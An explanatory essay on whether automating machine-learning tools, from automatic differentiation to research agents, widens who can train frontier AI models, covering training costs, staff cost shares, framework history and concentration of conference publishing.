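# Whether automating machine-learning tools widens or narrows the set of actors who can train frontier models

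## What it takes to train a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. The best-known are OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, all made by American companies. Very few organisations can build such a model, and the usual explanation is money, since training one takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute. Training also takes skilled people, and software has long been taking over parts of their work. Researchers once derived by hand the calculus that a new neural network needed in order to learn. Programs now do that, and AI systems have begun to write training code, run experiments and suggest what to try next. This automation might let many more organisations train frontier models, or it might change very little if compute is what keeps them out.

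### How training works

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, called parameters. A modern language model has billions of them, and training is the process that sets their values. The computer runs a batch of text through the network, measures how wrong the network's predictions are with a single number (the loss), and calculates the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a tiny change in each parameter. Then it moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

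new θ = old θ − η × ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size. The computer repeats this update over a vast body of text. The developer then usually trains the model further on examples of good answers, and by trial and error on tasks whose results can be checked.

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it involves. For language models, a common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) also uses this approximation. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training run took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-4, from 2023, was probably the first model to pass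 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025).

Getting from FLOP to dollars takes one more formula. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, use this one:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

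Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for the main phase of training, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on Nvidia H800s, which have a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, needs some 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. Utilisation depends heavily on software, and raising it from 25 to 35% would cut the cost by more than a quarter.

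Training a frontier model takes compute, data, skilled people and a great deal of software. Developers need compute for the final run, which produces the released model, and for the trial runs and tests that come before it. The compute used for these earlier runs and tests is called experiment compute. A growing share of the data is text and practice tasks that other models have generated.

ML tooling is the software and procedures people use to build models. Its automation has progressed roughly from low-level tasks to high-level ones. It began with gradients, which frameworks such as PyTorch (software libraries for building and training neural networks) calculate directly from the code that defines the network. Libraries and compilers now produce much of the low-level code for GPUs, the chips on which most training runs, though specialists still write some of the most demanding pieces.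 Other programs handle distributed training, which means splitting a model across thousands of chips, synchronizing them and recovering when one fails. Search programs tune settings such as the step size. The newest tools are research agents, AI systems that write code, run experiments and act on the results with little human help. Automation has probably made the least progress in choosing which ideas to test.

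### Three questions about access

"Who can train AI?" can mean who can train a useful model, such as a classifier for medical scans or a small language model for one firm's documents. It can also mean who can reach a fixed capability level, such as that of GPT-4 in 2023. The hardest standard to meet is training at the frontier, which means matching the best performance that exists at each date as it rises.

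The answers can differ because better chips and algorithms have two effects. They make any given capability cheaper, so more actors can reach it (Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect), and they let every budget, including the largest, buy more capability (the performance effect). A university could therefore become able to train a model that only OpenAI could have trained a few years earlier and still be no closer to the frontier.

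A new tool might greatly widen the first group and leave the last unchanged, so a claim that software "democratises AI" needs checking against each question separately.

### Where the money goes

Cottier and colleagues made the most detailed public breakdown of frontier training costs. Their data stop at the end of 2023, so the dollar figures are out of date. They studied 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when released, and estimated the cost of each final training run as the energy it used plus the depreciation of its chips during the run. By this measure, GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million, and the cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

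Buying GPT-4's hardware outright would have cost about $800 million, twenty times as much. A newcomer who can rent would pay closer to the smaller figure. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI itself owned no significant amount of AI compute in 2024 and paid cloud companies instead. Renting at today's frontier also requires large commitments. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, adds up the compute deals named in Anthropic's 2026 stock-market prospectus to roughly $800 billion, much of which Anthropic cannot cancel.

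Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost, including experiments and staff, of four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Research and engineering staff made up 29–49% of the total when pay in company shares was included and 19–33% when it was not. With shares included, hardware made up 47–64% and energy only 2–6%. These estimates are rough because the team inferred labour from lists of contributors, assuming for most models that a typical contributor had spent about a fifth of their time on the project. They also thought the 49% for Gemini Ultra was unusually high. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the list of contributors grew from 25 names to 284 and hardware costs over the whole development rose from $4 million to $90 million, but the staff share hardly changed because spending on staff grew about as fast as spending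 on hardware.

The study leaves out data-centre buildings and the cost of acquiring data, which can be high. Financial Express reported in *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* that Anthropic's costs for 2025 included $1.5 billion to settle Bartz, a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies of their books.

The estimate for experiments has aged worst. Cottier and colleagues had little data, so they assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run, with a median of 2.2. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, which gave Denain and Wu better data. They compared these disclosures with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

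| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | R&D compute per dollar of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, basic research and models that were never released. None of the three shares is precise. The OpenAI total comes from investor documents that journalists saw, and about 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending is a guess about one video model. The table also counts dollars, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the gap in computing operations is probably smaller. But only a very large error would make final runs the bigger expense at any of these companies.

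Anthropic, a leading developer, spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic's prospectus does not separate training from research, so it does not show how much the company spent on training alone.

If experiments take so much more compute than Cottier and colleagues assumed, their estimates of staff's share of costs are probably too high. Company accounts are one way to check. According to figures Epoch AI compiled from the companies' Hong Kong filings, staff made up 23% of all expenses at Z.ai in the first half of 2025 and 15% at MiniMax in the first three quarters. Staff made up 28% and 25%, respectively, of spending on just staff and R&D compute, which is closer to the cost of making models.

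Anthropic's spending is harder to classify. Compute and infrastructure took $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filings* (Reuters). After the Bartz settlement, about 30% of operating expenses remains for staff, marketing and everything else. But the accounts understate staff costs because, as of June 2026, they included nothing for a large class of share awards that depend on the listing going ahead. A listing at the end of that month would have added $2.9 billion of expense at once, according to *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (NDTV Profit). Most of the $26.8 billion in the headline will enter the accounts over about two years on average, as employees work the time required for their awards.

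### A ceiling on the savings

A quarter is a fair round number for the staff share, then, with real uncertainty on both sides. It puts a limit on what labour-saving tools can do for the cost of a model. Let s be the staff share and a the fraction of staff work that tools take over for free. The new cost is

(1 − a × s) × old cost

If staff account for 25% of the total cost (s = 25%), replacing every employee (a = 1) leaves 75% of the cost, and replacing half of them leaves 87.5%. In practice the saving is smaller because research agents also need compute.

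If costs at the frontier keep growing 2.4-fold a year, they will cancel out a 25% saving in about four months. Even with a staff share of 49%, the highest in the study by Cottier and colleagues, this would take only about nine months. On this arithmetic, an organisation that could afford a frontier model only because of such tools would be priced out again within the year.

This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it makes two assumptions that may well be false.

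Judging the importance of skilled labour by its share of costs assumes that anyone can hire skilled people at the going wage. Cost shares are based on what successful developers paid their staff, so they reveal little about a developer who cannot hire such staff at all. Economists often model production as something like K^0.75 × L^0.25, where K is compute and L is skilled labour. In that model, labour receives a quarter of the spending, but output is zero without it, however many chips there are. How easily compute and labour can replace each other in real AI research is disputed. Pilz and colleagues make the same point, arguing that large-scale training is a hard engineering problem and that access to compute does not guarantee a powerful model.

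Skill is scarce. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts early-career research salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, about twice those at the Chinese developer DeepSeek after adjusting for purchasing power, and describes rich laboratories poaching researchers from others. A ministry or a university also has no fast-rising shares to offer. One star hire is not enough either. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, though many of them do not train models. But DeepSeek built strong models at the lower salaries, so the necessary skill is unobtainable at any wage for only some would-be developers. For them, a tool that supplies the missing skill is worth far more than a 25% discount. They are a small group at the moving frontier, since they must have billions for compute and still lack a team.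 There could be many more of them at a fixed capability level, where the compute bill is lower.

The ceiling also assumes that compute costs stay constant, but research partly aims to reduce them. Pilz and colleagues give two examples. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Cheaper hardware accounts for some of these reductions and better algorithms for the rest. If automated research speeds up algorithmic progress, it reduces spending on the other three quarters of the budget, so the savings are no longer limited to the staff share.

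Experiments are an obvious place to cut costs. Suppose staff take a quarter of the budget, compute takes the rest, and nine-tenths of the compute goes to experiments. Tools that made half of those experiments unnecessary would save about a third of the total cost, more than dismissing the entire staff would. Copying can also reduce the number of experiments, since a developer who knows what worked elsewhere can skip many of the failures. MiniMax's relatively high share for final runs might be a sign of this, as Denain and Wu suggest, but Z.ai shows no such pattern, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% when its video models are excluded.

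Efficiency gains help most in reaching a fixed level of capability. At the frontier, a developer can use them to train a better model. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an exception to its usual practice of scaling up about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation, but Epoch AI expects growth in training compute to resume. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing power still roughly quadrupled in 2025.

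## The historical case: from hand-derived gradients to automatic differentiation

Gradient calculation is the most completely automated part of model building. In the early 2010s, researchers with unusual network designs often had to work out the derivatives on paper, which almost nobody does today. This is a useful precedent for research agents because software made a scarce skill widely available, and enough time has passed to see what became scarce in its place. However, it is only one case, and calculus is a much narrower skill than research.

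### Deriving a gradient by hand

Training moves each parameter against its gradient, so it requires a way to calculate that gradient. Developers used to derive a formula with calculus, write code for it, and check the code against a numerical estimate.

A very small network is enough to show the work. It has one input x, a target y, two parameters w1 and w2, and this loss:

L = (w2 × relu(w1 × x) − y)²

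The function relu, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Let x = 2, w1 = 3, w2 = 0.5 and y = 1. Then w1 × x is 6, relu leaves it at 6, the prediction is 0.5 × 6 = 3, the error is 3 − 1 = 2, and the loss is 4.

By the chain rule, the derivative of a nested function is the product of the derivatives of its parts. Write h for the output of relu and p for the prediction. The builder then gets

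∂L/∂w2 = 2(p − y) × h = 2 × 2 × 6 = 24

∂L/∂w1 = 2(p − y) × w2 × relu′(w1 × x) × x = 2 × 2 × 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 4

where relu′, the slope of relu, is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The loss is six times as sensitive to w2 as to w1. With a step size of 0.01, one update moves w1 to 2.96 and w2 to 0.26, and the loss falls from 4 to about 0.29.

Next the builder has to write these formulas as code. Mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice, because a program with a wrong gradient usually runs without an error and just trains badly. The standard check, called finite differences, is to change one parameter slightly and measure how much the loss changes. Raising w2 from 0.5 to 0.501 raises the loss to 4.024036, and dividing the increase by 0.001 gives 24.036, close enough to 24. The same test on w1 gives 4.001.

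With two parameters, deriving the gradients by hand takes a few minutes. Real networks have many kinds of layer, with whole matrices of parameters. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) describes the manual work as slow and prone to error. *Lecture 6* (Grosse, about 2019), from a university course, compares it to writing assembly language, which is worth doing a couple of times to learn how things work underneath.

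The builder must also redo this work whenever the design changes. Suppose the builder decides that squaring gives outliers too much weight and switches to the absolute error, L = |p − y|. The factor 2(p − y) in both gradient formulas must then become +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the error. The correct gradients are now 6 for w2 and 1 for w1. If the builder forgets to update the code, the code will keep producing 24 and 4. In this example, those values are four times too large but point in the right direction, so the loss would still fall and the mistake could go unnoticed for a long time.

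### The same gradient by software

Automatic differentiation removes the need to derive gradients by hand. The software needs derivative rules only for elementary operations, such as multiplication or relu. It records every operation and its result while the program calculates the loss, then goes through the record backwards and applies the rules one at a time. This is called reverse-mode automatic differentiation, and for neural networks it amounts to backpropagation.

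The record for the small network with the squared loss has five lines. The backward sweep fills in the last column from the bottom up.

| Operation | Value | Gradient of the loss with respect to this value |
|---|---|---|
| a = w1 × x | 6 | 2 |
| h = relu(a) | 6 | 2 |
| p = w2 × h | 3 | 4 |
| r = p − y | 2 | 4 |
| L = r² | 4 | 1 |

The sweep starts with 1 at L, because the loss changes one-for-one with itself. The rule for squaring multiplies by 2r, which gives 4 at r. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the gradient, so p also gets 4. The rule for multiplication gives each input the incoming gradient times the other input, so w2 gets 4 × 6 = 24, one of the two answers, and h gets 4 × 0.5 = 2. Relu had a positive input, so the 2 passes through to a. The multiplication rule then gives 2 × 2 = 4 for w1, the other answer.

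To switch to the absolute error again, the builder edits one line of the program, so the last recorded operation becomes L = |r|. The built-in rule for absolute values gives a derivative of 1 at r instead of 4, and the same sweep produces gradients of 6 for w2 and 1 for w1. Nobody has to derive anything, and there is no separate gradient code to keep up to date.

The software also needs no special handling for a parameter that appears in two places. People deriving gradients by hand commonly make the mistake of forgetting the second path. If a single weight w replaced both w1 and w2, with w = 1 and the same x and y, the sweep would reach it twice. Each visit would contribute 4, and the software would add the two contributions to get the correct gradient of 8.

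Because the software works from a record of the operations that ran, the program can contain loops and branches. *Automatic Differentiation*, a chapter of an online textbook, illustrates this with a function that doubles a number until its size reaches 1,000, then multiplies it by 100 if it is negative. An input of 0.3 is doubled twelve times, so the slope there is 2¹² = 4,096. An input of −0.75 is doubled eleven times and then multiplied by 100, so the slope is 204,800. The software computes both slopes correctly. At an input where the number of doublings jumps, the function has no slope, but the software still returns one based on the operations that ran.

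Someone still has to write the derivative rule for each elementary operation, but only once for all users. PyTorch, now one of the main frameworks, came with rules for most of its built-in functions. Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019) explain in *PyTorch* that a user who adds a new elementary operation must supply its derivative by hand.

### Why one backward sweep is enough

A single sweep can produce billions of derivatives because all of them are derivatives of the same number, the loss. Each intermediate value needs only one gradient, which the sweep reuses for every parameter further back. In the example, the sweep uses the gradient of 4 at p for both w1 and w2.

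The cost follows from counting operations. For each operation in the forward calculation, the sweep carries out one matching backward operation, and its cost is at most a fixed multiple of the forward cost. Multiplying two numbers takes one multiplication forwards and two backwards, one for each input. Adding this up over the whole program gives

cost of the loss and its gradient ≤ ω × cost of the loss alone

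where ω depends on the kinds of operation and on how one counts, but not on the number of parameters. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, calls this the cheap gradient principle. If the program uses only additions, subtractions and multiplications, and one counts only the multiplications, ω is 3. For programs in general, Baydin and colleagues put the constant below 6 and typically between 2 and 3.

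The principle depends on the function having only one output. A function with a thousand outputs would generally need a thousand backward sweeps. Forward mode instead carries derivatives along from the inputs while the program runs, but it needs one pass for each parameter. That suits functions with few inputs and many outputs, whereas a neural network's loss has many parameters and one output.

Finite differences have the same drawback as the forward mode. A gradient for n parameters takes n + 1 calculations of the loss. For GPT-3, a single training step would need 175 billion forward passes, while a step using a backward sweep takes about as much computation as three. Baydin and colleagues timed the methods on a formula from the physics of fluids. With 50 variables, finite differences took 29 times as long as the formula, and the multiple was still rising. The reverse mode took about twice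 as long as the formula with either 8 or 50 variables. Finite differences are also inexact, since a large step ignores the function's curvature and a tiny one magnifies rounding error. Neural networks tolerate small errors well, so the main obstacle is the amount of computation.

Computer algebra systems such as Mathematica offer another route, symbolic differentiation, which turns a formula into a formula for its derivative. The new formula can be enormous. In an example from Baydin and colleagues, applying the rule v → 4v(1 − v) three times to a number x gives a single product, but its derivative, before simplification, has four long terms that repeat most of the same factors. The length can grow exponentially with further steps.

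How much automatic and symbolic differentiation differ is disputed. *On the Equivalence of Automatic and Symbolic Differentiation* (2019) argues that reverse-mode and symbolic differentiation carry out the same operations, and that it is a myth that only symbolic differentiation produces swelling expressions. Grosse comes close to the same view when teaching the subject, explaining that if you name every repeated piece of the formula and use the name each time, you more or less end up with automatic differentiation. The disagreement matters little to someone building a tool, because any workable method has to store and reuse intermediate results. A tool that works on a recorded run can also handle programs that no single formula describes.

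Storing those results takes memory. In the example, the sweep needed the 6 at h and the 2 at r, so the software had to keep them. In the worst case, memory use grows in proportion to the number of operations. Builders can reduce it by storing only some results and recalculating the rest during the sweep. Baydin and colleagues cite one method for recurrent networks that cut memory use by up to 95% while using 33% more computation.

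### Decades on the shelf

Automatic differentiation is much older than its use in machine learning. Wengert published the forward mode in 1964. Seppo Linnainmaa, by his own account, thought of the reverse mode in 1970. He wanted to estimate how rounding errors build up in long calculations, and he did not promote the method as a way to compute gradients efficiently. Ostrowski had found it some five years earlier while modelling chemical processes. In 1980 Speelpenning wrote the first program that automatically applied the reverse mode to code in a general-purpose language. Griewank reinvented the idea in 1987, when a colleague challenged him to name a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much work as the function itself.

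Neural-network researchers independently discovered backpropagation more than once, and it became famous in 1986 through Rumelhart and his colleagues. But it spread as a recipe that people applied by hand to each new network. Meanwhile, engineers and atmospheric scientists were using software that differentiated whole simulations. According to Baydin and colleagues, researchers in machine learning and automatic differentiation were largely unaware of each other's work until very recently. Exceptions included SN, a neural-network simulator that Léon Bottou and Yann LeCun built in 1988, and its successor Lush, both of which included automatic differentiation.

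Baydin and colleagues attribute part of the neglect to people mistaking automatic differentiation for numerical or symbolic differentiation. Habit probably played a part too. Most networks reused the same few layer types, so a group could derive the gradients for each one once and keep the code. Machine learning didn't have a widely used automatic differentiation tool until almost thirty years after Speelpenning's program.

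### What each tool made unnecessary

Before full automatic differentiation became common, researchers used libraries of ready-made layers. The developers of nn, a library in the scientific computing framework Torch, wrote each layer's gradient by hand, and users stacked the layers to build networks. In Caffe, from the University of California, Berkeley, users described a network in a configuration file, and each layer came with its own forward and backward code for CPUs and GPUs. Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Caffe* that replicating a published result could take months of work, so they also released trained models with the code and recipes behind them. Anyone who needed only standard layers could use these libraries to train a network without deriving gradients or writing GPU code.

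Anyone who wanted something new still had to derive its gradients by hand. The post *autograd for torch*, by Twitter's machine-learning team, describes the usual routine for a custom loss function in Torch: define a new module, write down the loss, derive its gradients, debug them, and import the module. Sharing weights between two halves of a network required working with the modules' internals.

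Theano, which a group at the University of Montreal began developing in 2008, removed most of that work. The user wrote the model as a mathematical expression in Python, and Theano stored it as a graph of operations. It then built a second graph for the gradient and compiled both into fast code. Among other chores, it also rewrote formulas that would lose precision on a real machine (Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues, 2016, *Theano*). A researcher could now invent a new combination of operations without deriving its gradient or knowing how to program a GPU.

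Theano required users to define the whole computation graph before running anything, so they were in effect writing in a second language inside Python. Loops required a special construct, and mistakes were hard to trace. Autograd, a small package by Dougal Maclaurin, David Duvenaud and Matt Johnson, removed the need for a graph language by recording ordinary numerical Python code as it ran, but it could not use GPUs. Twitter's team brought the same approach to Torch, where models written entirely in the new style ran about half as fast as before.

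Chainer, from the Tokyo company Preferred Networks, combined this style with GPU support. Its developers call the style "define-by-run" because running the program defines the network (Tokui, Okuta and colleagues, *Chainer*, 2019). A researcher who knew Python could now build a network that changed shape from one input to the next, and debug it with ordinary tools.

Google's TensorFlow went back to a graph written in advance, this time to spread work over many machines. DistBelief, Google's earlier system, kept a model's parameters on special servers whose code was in C++. Even a modest change to the training rule, such as adding momentum, which gives each parameter a running velocity built up from past gradients, meant changing that code. Abadi, Barham and colleagues (2016), in *TensorFlow*, write that most of their users, who worked at Google, could not make such changes. TensorFlow let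 them write the new rule in a few lines of Python, so they no longer needed to know systems programming, at least for experiments on a cluster that someone else had set up.

PyTorch came mainly from Facebook. In *Automatic differentiation in PyTorch*, Paszke, Gross and colleagues trace its design to Chainer and the two autograd packages. PyTorch made define-by-run fast, so researchers had less reason to rewrite their prototypes in a faster framework. The developers were willing to give up 10% of speed for a much simpler tool, but not 100%. The library caught on quickly, and 296 papers submitted to ICLR 2019, a leading machine-learning conference, mentioned it.

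Google released JAX in December 2018, with some of autograd's creators on the team. It traces a Python function, differentiates it, and passes the result to XLA, the optimising compiler that TensorFlow also uses. This spares users some of the hand-tuning that fast code used to need. But, as *Engineering Trade-Offs in Automatic Differentiation* explains, they have to write functions whose results depend only on their inputs and use special constructs for some loops.

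Theano's developers stopped work on it in 2017, according to *Unveiling the frontiers of deep learning* (2023). The university project had shown what automatic differentiation software could do, and technology companies took over building the main tools. The companies released them for free, so a student could compute gradients with the same software as a Google engineer.

It is hard to say how much all this sped up research. Twitter reported a dramatic gain, but it was describing its own team's product and conceded that the time it takes to specify and debug a model is difficult to benchmark. It also said that autograd made nothing possible that older libraries could not already do. The lack of such tools had not held back the best teams. AlexNet, which set off the deep learning boom in 2012, trained for six days on two GPUs with a library that Alex Krizhevsky had written himself. Automatic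 differentiation probably helped the leaders try more designs. It also let people who could never have written Krizhevsky's code build networks instead of only reading about them. Estimating how many did so requires statistics on participation.

### Free to derive, not free to compute

Automatic differentiation spares people from deriving gradients by hand, but the computer still has to run the backward pass at every training step. As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. The forward pass uses two of these, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. The backward pass uses about four, because it computes gradients both for the parameters and for the values passed between layers. In GPT-3's training run, the backward pass took roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and correct hand-written gradient code would have needed just as many.

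How fast a chip runs these operations depends on the code beneath the framework. Abadi and colleagues quote an independent benchmark of four libraries, all training the same image networks on the same type of GPU. On one network, GoogleNet, the time for the same training step varied sevenfold, from 1,935 milliseconds in Caffe to 445 in TensorFlow and 270 in Neon, a library with routines hand-written in assembly language. Caffe was slower than TensorFlow because it used simpler routines, while TensorFlow relied on a library from the chip maker Nvidia. People who could write fast routines were already more valuable than people who could apply the chain rule. Similarly, Grosse notes that the core of a working automatic differentiation system fits in under 200 lines of Python, and that much of the bulk of TensorFlow and PyTorch comes from supporting many operations and getting full speed out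 of the GPU.

Larger models then added the problem of using many chips at once. In 2016 Abadi and colleagues described training on hundreds of GPU servers and identified coordination as the main limit on adding more. If every machine has to finish a step before any can start the next, one slow machine delays the rest. Adding a few spare machines and ignoring the last to finish raised throughput by up to 15%. Machines also failed during long runs, so the software regularly saved the parameters to disk.

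These difficulties are much worse at the scale of recent models. Training with a common method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the parameter, its gradient and some running averages, or about 2.8 terabytes for a model the size of GPT-3. An Nvidia H800 has 80 gigabytes, so the model has to be spread over at least 35 chips before it processes any text. Someone must decide how to divide the model so that the chips spend their time calculating rather than waiting for each other's results, because automatic differentiation doesn't do this.

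A training run the size of GPT-4's, about 11 million chip-hours, would last about 46 days on 10,000 chips. If each chip fails once in five years on average, one will fail every four or five hours, or some 250 times during the run. A team that recovers in minutes loses little time, but one that loses two hours to each failure needs three more weeks to finish.

Engineers with the skill to raise utilisation from 25 to 35% save about $6 million on this run. The same improvement would save about $600 million on a run a hundred times as large. A researcher with one GPU has no use for this skill.

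Training models on large clusters is a harder skill to acquire than deriving gradients was. Anyone with a textbook could learn to derive gradients and check the results with finite differences. Learning to run training on 10,000 chips requires access to that many, because many important faults do not appear on ten. Software has since automated parts of this work too, and research agents may automate more. But the developers of such software also need large clusters to test it on, and few organisations have them.

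## Participation in AI research and the number of frontier developers since 2012

LinkedIn skill listings, conference papers and companies' model announcements partly show how many people took up the free frameworks and how far they got. Far more people learned to build neural networks, but over the same years a small number of companies came to train nearly all of the largest ones.

### A scarce skill becomes common

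Google released TensorFlow on 9 November 2015, surprising people who had expected the company to keep such software private. In *Engineering value*, Rock (2022) treats the release as a natural experiment because it suddenly made a rare skill easier to learn, for reasons unrelated to the other companies that needed it.

Rock begins with a simple model of who bothers to learn. Abler people learn more cheaply, so a person of ability θ pays a cost of k/θ, and learns the skill if

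wage with the skill − wage without it ≥ k/θ

Suppose the skill adds $20,000 to a person's pay and k is $40,000. Only people with a θ of at least 2 will learn it. If a new tool halves k, everyone with a θ of at least 1 will. The extra supply then lowers the pay premium, so some of them no longer learn the skill. Among employers, cheaper skills mostly benefit those that have already paid for the data, systems and projects that such workers need, because other companies still have to build these.

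To test this, Rock used LinkedIn data on the skills of employees at publicly traded companies, excluding Google, from 2014 to 2017. People began adding deep-learning skills to their profiles much faster in late 2015, and Google searches for the subject rose at about the same time. Rock then compared how the market value of companies with more and less AI skill changed after the release. An extra 1% of AI skills was associated with an extra $7 million to $11 million in market value. Without the fifth of companies with the most AI skills, the figure drops to about $3 million and is only weakly significant.

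Rock also compared companies that had AI staff in 2015 with a weighted mix of companies that had none but whose value had followed a similar path until then. The 605 companies with any AI skills gained an average of $1.6 billion. The 60 that already used deep learning gained an average of $14.3 billion, with an error range of about $5 billion to $24 billion.

Across those 60 companies, the estimate adds up to about $860 billion, which is a lot to attribute to a free software library, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size. Rock accepts that another event in the same quarter could have caused the rise. Companies with more AI skills did not become more productive in these years, so the gain reflected investors' expectations.

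If the direction is right, the skill spread widely while most of the money went to companies that had started early. But a LinkedIn profile is weak evidence of ability. Someone who lists TensorFlow can probably train a useful classifier but may never have used more than one GPU.

### What the owners got out of it

Google and Facebook (now Meta) had their own reasons to give their frameworks away. Rock mentions MapReduce, an earlier Google system for processing data. Outsiders later developed free software of the same kind, and people who knew that version needed retraining to work at Google. With TensorFlow, students could learn Google's own tool before Google hired them. Google could also rent computers to TensorFlow users through its growing cloud business.

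The companies also hoped to get free improvements to their software. According to *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024), Jeff Dean of Google said when TensorFlow was released that he hoped outsiders would help build it, and Mark Zuckerberg has spoken publicly about how much Meta gained from outside contributions to PyTorch. Meta gave up formal control of PyTorch in 2022 by donating it to a foundation.

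Common tools also turn into standards. *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* (Langenkamp and Yue, 2022) drew on interviews with users of the software. According to the summary in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024), it found that free release helped to create standards, which made tools work together and attracted more users. A standard is useful to both a student in Nairobi and Google, but Google also has data centres to rent out and thousands of engineers who already know the software.

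Free frameworks probably strengthened the companies behind them. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) counts software ecosystems among the assets that keep power concentrated in a few companies, but the paper is a literature review with no measurements of its own. Rock's estimates don't settle the question either, because they exclude Google. The size of the benefit to Google and Meta is unknown.

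### Who publishes at the leading conferences

Researchers need more than a framework to publish at the field's leading conferences. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied who publishes there. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer-science conferences held between 2000 and 2019 and sorted them by the authors' employers. Ten of the conferences were about AI. The other 47 covered subjects where deep learning was little used, such as algorithms and mobile computing.

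The study uses 2012 as its turning point because AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest that year and showed how much GPUs could do for neural networks. For each AI conference, the study uses a synthetic control, a combination of other conferences that followed the same course before 2012, to predict how many papers each group would have published if deep learning had not taken off. The table gives the difference between the actual and predicted numbers of papers, per AI conference per year.

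| Group | Each paper counts once for every group with an author on it | Each paper split among its authors |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44 | +22 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 | +18 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | no clear effect | −6 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | no clear effect | −6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 | −12 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 | −7 |

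The two columns differ because many papers have authors from several institutions. If a professor at a university ranked between 101 and 200 writes a paper with three co-authors from Google, the university is credited with a full paper in the left column and a quarter of a paper in the right. By the count in the right column, every group of universities outside the top 50 lost ground.

A minus sign means that a group published less than predicted, not necessarily less than it used to. Ahmed and Wahed adjust for the size of each conference, so a university in a growing field can publish more papers than before and still fall short of the prediction.

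Most of the growth in companies' papers came from partnerships with universities. Papers written only by company staff rose by 8 per conference per year, while papers written jointly with universities rose by 41. Of the joint papers, 26 involved a university in the top 50 and only 4 involved one ranked 301–500, with some involving both. A professor without GPUs could get access to them through a co-author at Google, and professors at famous universities found such co-authors far more easily.

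The general pattern holds up under several checks. Ahmed and Wahed find no effect when they apply the same method to software-engineering conferences, or when they assume the shock came in 2009. The exact numbers are less robust. With the US News university ranking instead of the QS one, the gain for the top 50 shrinks from 40 papers to 19, and the loss for the lowest group is no longer statistically significant.

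Ahmed and Wahed argue that compute is the cause. They show that abstracts from large technology companies mention deep learning and GPUs more often, while those from lower-ranked universities more often discuss older methods and the cost of computation. They also find that companies' presence grew along with the compute used in each year's best-known models. This second finding is weak evidence because the compute figure is the same for every institution in a given year, so anything else that grew quickly after 2012 would fit about as well.

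Salaries grew quickly. According to a count cited by Ahmed and Wahed, large companies hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. A department that loses its only deep-learning specialist will publish less on deep learning, even if it has plenty of GPUs.

### Why the effect of the tools is hard to isolate

Frameworks, GPUs, large datasets and investors' money all reached AI research within a few years of each other. To separate their effects, a researcher would normally look for places that got one without the others, but these are nearly impossible to find because the frameworks were free to download. A university in the top 50 and one in the fourth hundred could both install TensorFlow on the day it was released, so no group without access can serve as a comparison.

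The timing does little to separate the effect of software tools from that of hardware. Technology companies published only slightly more papers than predicted until about 2014. The gap grew most from 2016, reaching around 180 papers per conference in 2019. TensorFlow appeared in late 2015 and PyTorch in 2016, but according to Ahmed and Wahed, specialised chips and training across many processors also took off around 2016.

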